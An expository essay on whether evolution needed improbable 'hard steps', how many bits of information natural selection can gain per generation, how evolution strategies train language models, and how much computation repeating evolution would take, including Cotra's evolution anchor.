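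These estimates are rough, because the timing varies a lot from one possible history to another. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing at least as early as we did is $0.8^7$, or 21%, so our timing would be unsurprising. With a hundred, the chance would be about 2 in 10 billion. The model is therefore much better at ruling out a long series of hard steps than at distinguishing three steps from six, and it can't rule out a single step with a chance of 1 in $10^{1000}$.

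Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates to estimate how long each step should take on average. Before using the dates, they treated every order of magnitude for each waiting time as equally likely, from the doubling time of fast bacteria to $10^{10}$ billion years. In a version with three transitions (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence), they started with a 27% probability that the chance of completing all three in time was above 1%. Taking the dates into account lowered that probability to 0.2%.

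The dates count strongly against very short waits, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of a billion trillion, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the longest waiting time considered were about 6 billion years, half of the final probability would be on cases where Earth had better than a 10% chance of success. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unrealistic given how little we know about these transitions. That's reasonable, but it means their result mostly shows that Earth's dates can't exclude extreme luck, rather than measuring how lucky Earth was.

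### Whether the environment set the pace

Mills and colleagues, who include Earth scientists, argue that a lack of oxygen could have greatly delayed our arrival. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, its atmosphere had almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of the present oxygen level, and Earth has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. If intelligence tends to evolve soon after conditions allow it, we should expect to find ourselves on an old planet even if our evolution involved no hard steps.

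Their other target is the assumption that events which happened only once must have been improbable. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and humans. Mills and colleagues describe several ways in which a likely event could look unique:

- Other examples may have died out without trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.
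- The first success may block later ones. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving the same ability.
- A success may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen around, and its descendants then filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also needs the environmental changes to be likely. If oxygen rarely builds up on planets like Earth, evolution's success here was still lucky, but because of geology rather than biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which land vertebrates and intelligence couldn't evolve until there was enough oxygen. This made shorter waits more plausible, but they still found a probability of over 60% that intelligence had less than a 1 in $10^{12}$ chance of evolving.

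Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the importance of the environment but keeps the hard steps. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after bacteria began producing it, and complex cells needed at least another billion years to transform the planet. Watson adds these delays to the model as periods when the next step can't happen. If they total $\Delta$, the last step comes on average at:

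$$\frac{nT+\Delta}{n+1}$$

The best-fitting number of steps is then the time used, minus the delays, divided by the time left.

The time left may also be longer. Most earlier studies concluded that land plants would run out of carbon dioxide in about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) finds that land plants could last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, depends less on temperature than those studies assumed. The table shows how both changes affect the number of hard steps, with 4.4 billion years already used.

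| Habitable time left (billion years) | Best-fitting number of hard steps, no delays | With 1.5 billion years of delays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (close to Carter's original assumption) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.86 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

So the evidence for four or more hard steps now looks weak. But fewer steps wouldn't make intelligence likely, because each one could still be extremely improbable.

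Some kinds of luck would also leave no sign in the timing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first type to appear takes over and usually can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets would then never reach that level, while the dates on those that did would look normal. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds that a critical step may appear early when it competes with a faster transition that leads to a dead end. If the critical step doesn't happen early, the faster transition happens first, and no observers evolve to study the timing.

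Observations of other planets could help settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson thinks we will almost certainly find none produced by life. Since other processes can also produce oxygen, Watson recommends looking for it together with methane, a combination that would be hard to explain without life.

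### Starting life and building a mind

The selection effect makes it harder to judge how likely the origin of life was than how likely intelligence was. Intelligence evolved separately in the octopus, but all known organisms share a common ancestor, so we have no second example of life originating. The main evidence from Earth's history is that life began early.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a recent estimate that this ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed, to calculate odds of at least 13 to 1 in favour of life starting quickly under Earth-like conditions. The hard-steps model roughly explains this figure. If life and intelligence were both hard steps in a window of 5.3 billion years, life would begin within the first 200 million years only about one time in 13. With three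 hard steps after life instead of one, the odds would be only about 7 to 1, because life would have had to start early to leave time for the later steps.

Odds of 13 to 1 are good evidence, but not enough to outweigh every starting opinion. Someone who thought a slow origin 1,000 times as likely as a fast one should still think it 77 times as likely afterwards. This is why Spiegel and Turner (2011) found, in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, that life's early start is consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life beginning. It is also why Brewer and colleagues still say that the early start doesn't rule out pessimistic possibilities. Kipping adds that the date of the ancestor may turn out to be wrong and that Earth-like conditions may be rare. Spiegel and Turner say that finding a single independent origin of life, on Earth or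 elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence.

If life had a low chance of beginning, replicators would be less likely to form by themselves in a chemical mixture. That would matter much less to someone building a mind, who can skip many of evolution's problems.

| Possible hard step | Can the designer of a mind skip it? |
|---|---|
| Origin of life and the genetic code | Yes, because computers already store and copy information |
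| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Yes, because computers run on electricity |
| Complex cells and multicellular bodies | Yes, because the hardware already exists |
| Nervous systems | Partly, because the machine needs some substitute, but engineers can study real neurons |
| The step from animal to human intelligence | No, unless a different design avoids it |

Someone who wants minds to evolve unaided from a simple digital replicator can skip fewer of the steps that evolution took on Earth. A computer provides the copying and the energy, but the evolving programs may still need their own equivalent of complex cells or nervous systems.

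The evidence about brains is the most relevant to a designer, and it's fairly encouraging. Convergence suggests that evolution didn't need extreme luck to get from the first nervous systems to clever animals. Timing suggests that there weren't many hard steps shortly before human intelligence appeared. If there were four hard steps and the last was the origin of human intelligence, the other three should fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4%, and within the last 70 million years, roughly the age of primates, about 5%.

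The evidence is still consistent with one very hard step at the end. Carter's first list of candidates paired the genetic code with a final breakthrough in brain development, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Convergence can't show that language was easy to evolve, because no other living species has anything equal to it. Timing can't show this either, because the last hard step can be arbitrarily hard.

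The success of trained AI systems avoids this problem, because people would have existed whether or not neural networks ever learned to use language. Their success is therefore evidence that designs capable of language aren't extraordinarily rare. But because the networks rely on human text, it is a poor guide to how easily evolution could find such a design.

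## How much information selection gains per generation

Evolution may have been a very slow way to find brains, even if it needed no extraordinary luck to produce them. Selection works only through differences in survival and reproduction, which are limited in each generation. Several researchers have tried to calculate the maximum number of bits of information that selection can therefore gain per generation. For a genome of 100 million sites, their results range from one bit to about 5,000, depending on their assumptions.

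### Survival in bits

One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and three bits among eight. In the simplest accounting, if half of all offspring survive, their survival conveys at most one bit. If each pair has 16 offspring and two survive, one in eight survives, so the maximum is three bits. The true figure is lower because many deaths have nothing to do with genes.

Bits also fit the arithmetic of selection. Suppose a type with a small advantage $s$ makes up a share $p$ of a population. In one generation, selection removes about $s(1-p)$ of the population, and the type's share rises by about $s\,p(1-p)$. Each unit of increase therefore costs $1/p$ in deaths, and the total cost of taking over from a starting share $p_0$ is:

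$$\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p}=\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The total number of deaths needed for selection to spread a type through a population doesn't depend on the size of its advantage, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. For a type that starts at 1%, the total is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, times the population size. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane discovered this, and according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that this multiple is exactly the information gained. In bits, it is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6.

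### Worden's speed limit

In 1995, Robert Worden argued that no species can gain information much faster than the simple accounting gives. He measured information by how far selection has narrowed a species' observable traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species with an even mix of blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the original paper, restates the result that if each pair has $b$ offspring on average, the long-run gain is less than about $\log_2(b/2)$ bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring. This limit applies to all the species' traits combined. Evolution can exceed it for short periods. For example, if moles lost their eyes but kept the genes for making them, their descendants could recover this complex organ in a few generations. Worden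 admits that the mathematics was not rigorous.

Worden uses the limit to estimate how much design information a brain contains. Animals with brains have existed for perhaps 100 million generations, so if selection added a tenth of a bit to brain design in each, brains could have gained about 10 million bits. Human brains expanded rapidly over the last two million years, or roughly 100,000 generations of 20 years. Even a full bit per generation over that period would add only 1% to the total. Worden concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the growth of the human brain mostly added more of the same circuits.

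If Worden is right, someone who had already built an ape's mind would need to design little more to build a human one. But a small amount of information can still be hard to find, and his limit leaves out the time spent waiting for the right mutation.

### Yudkowsky's bound on useful DNA

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the one-bit figure to estimate how much of a mammal's genome selection can protect from copying errors. He started from the principle of "one mutation, one death". In a stable population, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying introduces them. A severe mutation may kill its first carrier, while one that kills 0.01% of its carriers can spread to about 10,000 of them before one dies. Removing either mutation takes about one death, so an unimportant gene needs as much selection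 to maintain as an important one.

Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. A genome with 100 million useful bases therefore gets about one harmful mutation each time it is copied, and Yudkowsky reasoned that one bit of selection per generation could not remove more than that. This would limit the useful part of the genome to 100 million bases, about 3% of the 3 billion in human DNA. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the limit would be 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

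Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not produce the expected limit, because sex can make each death remove more than one mutation.

### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay described this effect in 1999. In his model, every site in the genome is either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles each generation by mating, and then the less fit half dies. Children get some sites from each parent, a process called recombination.

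With 100 million sites set at random, the average individual has 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^8}/2=5{,}000$. The better half of a bell curve lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the first round of deaths raises the average by about 4,000 good sites. If mating thoroughly reshuffles the sites, the survivors' children vary about as much as their parents' generation did, and selection can do nearly the same again. When a share $f$ of the $G$ sites is good, the share grows at this rate per generation:

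$$\frac{df}{dt}\approx0.8\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{G}}$$

Going from half good to all good takes about $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{G}/0.8$, or 20,000, generations. Each of the 100 million sites gains one bit by going from an even mix to a single version, as eye colour does in Worden's example. The total gain is 100 million bits, an average of 5,000 bits per generation. At one bit per generation, the same change would take 100 million generations.

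MacKay found that a population without recombination gains at most about one bit per generation. Children are near-copies of their parents, so once the best existing genome has taken over, new variation comes only from mutation.

A summary of the LessWrong discussion uses the same reasoning to argue against Yudkowsky's bound. Suppose individuals carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Removing the half with the most mutations lowers the average by about eight, so selection can offset eight new mutations per genome rather than one. If selection removes the worse half perfectly, the largest genome it can maintain grows as the inverse square of the error rate. At one error per 100 million bases, selection could maintain around $10^{16}$ bases, so the whole human genome could easily be meaningful.

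### How Yudkowsky and Worden responded

Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but not the broader view that species gain about one bit per generation. He argued that this rate fits the time evolution has taken, and that we don't see species gaining thousands of bits per generation. These observations show that evolution has usually been slow, but not that it had to be slow, because a species that already suits its surroundings may gain almost nothing for a million years, whatever its maximum speed.

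Worden stood by his limit. MacKay had blamed the disagreement on Worden's assumption that an individual's genes fix its chance of having children, regardless of its competitors. Worden rejected this explanation and instead blamed MacKay's assumption of additive fitness, in which each site makes its own small contribution. A protein's shape depends on its parts in combination. If a cell needs a chain of chemical reactions, losing one enzyme can stop the whole chain, so fitness is more like a product than a sum.

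Multiplying fitness effects instead of adding them doesn't by itself undermine MacKay's result, because his model uses only the ranking of individuals, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The serious problem is mutations that help in one genome and harm in another. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a standard model of such interactions. If sites don't interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects every other, the population gets stuck after about $\ln(3L-1)$ beneficial mutations, where $L$ is the number of sites, which is about 20 mutations for 100 million sites.

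Real genomes are somewhere between these extremes. Additive fitness seems a reasonable assumption for a trait like height, which depends on many genes with small effects, but a poor one for the evolution of a new protein.

Worden also considers a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. He divides it into ten stages of four bits, each with a 2% advantage. A stage needs about 130 generations to spread from one individual in 16 to half the population, so all ten need 1,300, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. But Worden assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one has spread. With recombination, useful variants can spread at the same time in different individuals and then come together in their descendants. If the ten stages were useful separately, they could all spread in about 130 generations, so Worden's example is convincing only for changes that have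 to happen in order.

The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* adds that Worden ignores selection among sperm, which can change how common a gene is without any animal dying or failing to breed.

### Population size and variation in fitness

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit that does not assume additive fitness. It measures information by comparing the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes with and without selection. If selection reliably produces particular letters at $n$ DNA sites that would otherwise be random, it has gained $2n$ bits.

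Their limit on the gain per generation is:

$$\Delta D\le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle$$

$N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. The cost $C$ measures how much fitness varies within the population, and $\langle C\rangle$ is its average. If type $g$ has share $x_g$ and relative fitness $w_g$ (its fitness divided by the population mean), then:

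$$C=\sum_g x_g w_g\log_2 w_g$$

When half the population dies and the other half has twice the average fitness, $C=\tfrac12\times2\times\log_2 2=1$. So the simple accounting gives the correct cost of selection, but the information gained can be up to $kN$ times as large.

Strong selection falls far short of this maximum. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 has a useful mutation, and only that individual may reproduce. The mutation's chance of taking over rises from 1% to 100%, a gain of 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Under very weak selection, a population of 100 can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost, because mostly random changes carry a mutation to fixation or extinction and selection only shifts the odds. Strong selection mostly makes the mutation spread faster, which this measure doesn't count unless it changes the final result. Hledík and colleagues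 say that Kimura and Worden found much stricter limits because their calculations left out chance.

The measure also counters another of Worden's objections, that only the number of good sites matters in MacKay's model, so a genome of $G$ sites can express only about $\log_2 G$ bits. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites and additive effects on one trait. By Worden's argument, the trait could hold about 10 bits, but selection kept it at values so rare among random genomes that it held 88 bits.

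For a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of 0.03, the limit is $2\times10{,}000\times0.03=600$ bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some adaptations were later reversed.

| Calculation | Main assumptions | Bits per generation | Generations to settle 100 million two-way sites |
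|---|---|---|---|
| Worden | Four offspring per pair | At most 1 | At least 100 million |
| MacKay | Additive fitness, thorough reshuffling, and death of the less fit half | About 5,000 on average | About 20,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues | 10,000 individuals and a cost of 0.03 | At most 600 | At least 170,000 |
| Peck and Waxman's extreme case | Every site affects every other | Almost none | Never, because evolution stops after about 20 changes |

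MacKay's figure is higher than 600 because he assumes much harsher selection. With a cost of 1, a population of 10,000 could gain up to 20,000 bits per generation.

Hledík and colleagues give no general limit on how much information selection can maintain, but their examples follow the same pattern. With strong selection and Yudkowsky's error rate, a unit of cost maintains about 69 million bits, which is not far from his bound. With weak selection and a population of 10,000, it could maintain nearly a trillion bits, far more than the genome can hold. Without recombination, the maximum is again close to the old bounds.

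One bit per generation is therefore roughly right for asexual populations and for strong selection on one variant at a time, but it isn't a general law. In his slides *Precision of adaptation*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins adds that to exceed this rate, sexual populations need to spread their genetic information over many sites.

### One score or billions of slopes

Gradient descent uses the slope of the network's error with respect to each parameter, rather than information about which networks survive. For a network with 7 billion parameters, engineers can calculate all 7 billion slopes with about as much computation as running the network a few times. The slopes aren't all independent, since they come from the same batch of training examples, but they give a direction in which to adjust every parameter. A fitness score is one number for the whole network and doesn't indicate which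 parameters were responsible.

Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms from the 1960s, estimate the missing directions by trial. In the version that concerns us here, each step goes as follows:

1. The computer makes $n$ mutants of a parent network by adding random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all its parameters.
2. It scores each mutant and calculates $Z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which the score is above or below average.
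3. It moves the parent by the average of the noise, weighted by those scores:

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

The parent moves towards mutants that score well and away from those that score badly. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) calculates how much of this movement is useful. On a straight slope with $d$ parameters and $n$ mutants, the parent moves an expected distance of $\alpha$ along the gradient and about $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ in irrelevant directions. The two distances are equal when there are about as many mutants as parameters. Estimating the gradient accurately for a network with 7 billion parameters would therefore take billions of mutants at every step.

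This made evolution strategies look hopeless for large models. Earlier researchers had used thousands of mutants for networks with at most a few million parameters, and one theoretical analysis found that the computation needed to search this way grows as the square of the number of parameters.

### Thirty mutants for billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless improved language models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 mutants per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, it could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares evolution strategies with the best of three versions of reinforcement learning.

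| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning for each model but used the same settings on every model for their own method, evolution strategies, so the tuning did not give their method an advantage.

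Dailey and colleagues explain how so few mutants can be enough. With 30 mutants and 7 billion parameters, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, but most of that movement does almost no harm. The expected harm is proportional to the total curvature of the landscape divided by the number of mutants, so parameters that hardly affect the score add almost nothing to it. Once there are enough mutants to make this harm small, adding more brings little further improvement. In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, that happened at around 30 mutants.

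They also found that all 30 mutants can be worse than the parent while the parent keeps improving. In a space with so many dimensions, the mutants are all almost the same distance from the parent, and moving that far lowers each one's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences in score still show which directions are better. Smaller mutations sometimes produced a mutant better than the parent, but training went more slowly because small irregularities in the scores hid the useful differences. Following only the best mutant worked less well than averaging all 30.

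Scoring 30 mutants on 800 puzzles yields at most $30\times\log_2 801 \approx 290$ bits. Over 500 steps, the model in this experiment therefore received less than 150,000 bits, or about 18 kilobytes, from its scores. That was enough to improve one skill substantially because the model had already learned most of what it needed through gradient descent in pretraining.

Training a model from scratch is a harder test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model this way, with up to 1,048,576 mutants per step. They reduced the work of generating each mutant by building the noise for each table of parameters from two lists of random numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and columns needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this size the shortcut adds 0.098%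 to the sampling variance.

Sarkar and colleagues have shown that mutation and scoring can train a language model without gradients. Their evolved model encoded new text at 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a different type of network trained on the same amount of data by plain gradient descent. Very small populations did much worse. At this scale, training without the directions that gradients provide still took about 180 times as much processor time.

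A population can also be too small for selection to gain any information. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers pairs of mutants in which one adds the noise that the other subtracts. If both members of every pair get the same score, the scores give no information about what to change, and a larger step size can't help.

Natural selection is in some respects closer to a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best offspring and discards the rest, than to an evolution strategy, which explicitly averages its mutants. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares the two methods on a rugged landscape with 128 parameters. The genetic algorithm never found the main peak when 32 or more of the parameters affected the score, whereas evolution strategies usually found it even when all 128 did. But sexual populations also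 do something like averaging. Recombination mixes the genes of many survivors, so the population's average can shift along a fitness gradient, as in Lande's equation, without any one individual having all the improvements.

### Whether evolution improves its own search

These comparisons treat mutations as random noise and the search method as fixed. Some biologists reply that evolution has also changed how new variants arise, making later searches more efficient than earlier ones. They call a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability.

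Recombination is the best-supported example, since it evolved and can enormously increase the rate of information gain. But adding it to an algorithm does not guarantee an improvement. In the comments on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky remarked that simple hill-climbing programs typically do as well as those that imitate sexual reproduction. We should expect this when good solutions depend on particular combinations, which recombination tends to break up.

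Another example is the way bodies develop. When a limb bone grows longer, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it, so a longer leg doesn't need a separate mutation for each. Suppose a working limb needed four matching changes, each occurring by chance in one mutant out of 1,000. Getting all four would take about 40 bits of selection, but only about 10 if development supplied three of them in response to the first. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* mentions this idea, called facilitated variation, among the ingredients that artificial systems may lack.

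Reusing parts helps for a similar reason. *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (Potter, 2026) discusses a simulation by the economist Brian Arthur that started with simple logic gates and randomly combined components that had already proved useful. It eventually built a circuit that adds four-bit numbers. Each new search had to combine only a few working modules, instead of arranging every gate at once.

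Mutation patterns can evolve too. Some disease-causing bacteria have repetitive stretches of DNA in the genes for their surface proteins. These stretches mutate unusually often, which helps the bacteria escape immune systems without damaging the rest of their genes.

None of this breaks Hledík and colleagues' limit, which covers only the information that selection adds to what mutation and development would produce anyway. But it does change how much selection a useful design requires, which is a good objection to estimates that treat every gene or brain connection as a separate random guess.

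Why evolvability increases is harder to explain, since selection doesn't act on future benefits. The increase may often be a side effect of selection for other traits. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* argues that selection favours genomes that tolerate mutations, and that this affects evolvability. Tolerant genomes can accumulate harmless differences, and some variants may then be one mutation away from something new. Lineages that adapt quickly may also outlast those that don't.

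Someone who wants to evolve a mind on a computer could build in some of these advantages, such as recombination and reusable modules. Others, such as a pattern of development that turns random mutations into workable brains, might have to evolve first, and nobody knows how long that would take.

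## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution

An evolutionary search has to simulate its creatures' lives before it can select among them. Estimates of how many bits selection gains per generation leave out the computation this takes, which could be enormous if every creature has a brain. Two well-known estimates try to measure it by adding up the computation done by all the nervous systems in Earth's history. Their unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s means FLOP per second.

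### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted only neurons. They left out the evolution of metabolism, which computers don't need because they run on electricity. The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to $10^{25}$ to cover other animals. Humans added almost nothing to the total for most of history. Before agriculture, there were fewer than $10^7$ people, each with under $10^{11}$ neurons, or less than $10^{18}$ neurons in total.

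Shulman and Bostrom then imagined running a billion years of evolution, longer than nervous systems have existed, in a single year. The computer has to simulate $10^{25}$ neurons at a billion times their natural speed. If one neuron costs $c$ FLOP/s to simulate in real time, the required speed is:

$$10^{25}\times10^{9}\times c=10^{34}\,c\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The amount of computation $c$ depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The last column of the table is the speed multiplied by the 32 million seconds in a year.

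| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of a system of neurons | 1–10 | $10^{34}$–$10^{35}$ | $3\times10^{41}$–$3\times10^{42}$ |
| Extremely simple neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ | $3\times10^{44}$ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ | $4\times10^{47}$ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | $10^9$–$10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$–$10^{44}$ | $3\times10^{50}$–$3\times10^{51}$ |

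Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating evolution would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be about $10^{34}$. Getting $10^{31}$ would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every 1,000 seconds.

This correction makes their pessimism about computing power more convincing. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by $10^{15}$, just about reaching $10^{31}$. Reaching $10^{34}$ would take about 120 years, and reaching $10^{44}$ almost 190.

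### Counting worms

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra gave several estimates of the computation needed to train such a system. One of them, called the evolution anchor, was the amount that all animal brains had performed since the first neurons.

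Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes the calculation. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to $10^{16}$ seconds. About $10^{21}$ nematodes, a kind of tiny worm, are alive at any time. If each performs 10,000 FLOP/s, together they perform $10^{25}$. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each would almost match the worms, but there were far fewer people for most of our history. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

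$$10^{16}\ \text{s}\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is close to the lowest total in the table, but partly by coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about $3\times10^{23}$ neurons in total, far fewer than Shulman and Bostrom count. Each of these neurons uses about 33 FLOP/s, whereas Cotra's figure for people works out to about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that higher rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neurons would need $4\times10^{45}$ FLOP. The choice of neuron model therefore matters much more than the choice of which animals to count. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that published estimates for a single human brain range from $10^{12}$ to $7\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

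### The largest training runs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer figure from the New York Times of nearly $10^{27}$ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. Each chip would then have averaged about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which is realistic for current hardware.

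Cotra's total of $10^{41}$ FLOP is about $10^{14}$ times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. The worms in her estimate perform as much computation as that training every 100 seconds. Infobae puts the cost of the training at between $500 million and $1 billion, so $10^{41}$ FLOP at the same price would cost hundreds of millions of times the world's annual economic output. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips in January 2026 were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, 15 million H100s would need about 200 billion years to perform Cotra's total.

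Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, training runs would reach $10^{41}$ FLOP in about 20 years. But part of the growth came from higher spending, which can't rise by many more orders of magnitude, so the price of computation would have to fall extraordinarily fast to sustain it.

### The cost of a world

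Sempere objects that Cotra counts the computation needed to simulate brains but not their environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a computer also has to simulate what there is to sense. Similarly, training a program to play Go requires simulating the board as well as running the player.

The size of this correction depends on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere estimates that the video game *Minecraft* needs about $5\times10^{11}$ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one such world throughout evolution would add about $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP. Over the same period, running a computer built to simulate the Earth's atmosphere would add about $4\times10^{29}$ FLOP. Both are tiny compared with $10^{41}$ FLOP.

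These additions are small because all $10^{21}$ animals share one world, and *Minecraft* computes very little about each of them. Simulating the world would take as much computation as simulating the brains if working out what each worm senses took just 10,000 FLOP/s. If every worm needed its own *Minecraft*, the total would be $5\times10^{48}$ FLOP.

A blogger called Meandering Moose proposes simulating molecules rather than just neurons, since evolution also acts on DNA and whole bodies. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the estimate as $10^{10}$ people with $10^{28}$ atoms each, multiplied by a million for other life and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second for $10^{16}$ seconds, this comes to $10^{60}$ FLOP. They consider the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP per atom much too low.

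Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would copy nature so closely. A designer could use abstract problems that reward reasoning, and might be able to test a creature with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. Using robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate one, but they would have to live in real time, so important steps might take millions of years. A simple artificial world is therefore probably the designer's best option, but nobody knows how simple it can be before intelligence stops being useful in it.

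### Limits from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil uses a different approach that avoids counting animals. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit. At the temperature of the Earth's surface, it is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that the Earth receives about $4\times10^{24}$ joules a year, mostly from sunlight, which is enough to erase about $10^{45}$ bits at this limit.

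Erdil then reduces this number for three reasons. Real systems use far more energy than the limit, which removes four or five orders of magnitude. Most of the energy doesn't contribute to evolution, which removes another two or three. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more. That leaves between $10^{34}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP a year. Erdil uses $10^{36}$, which gives $10^{45}$ FLOP over a billion years.

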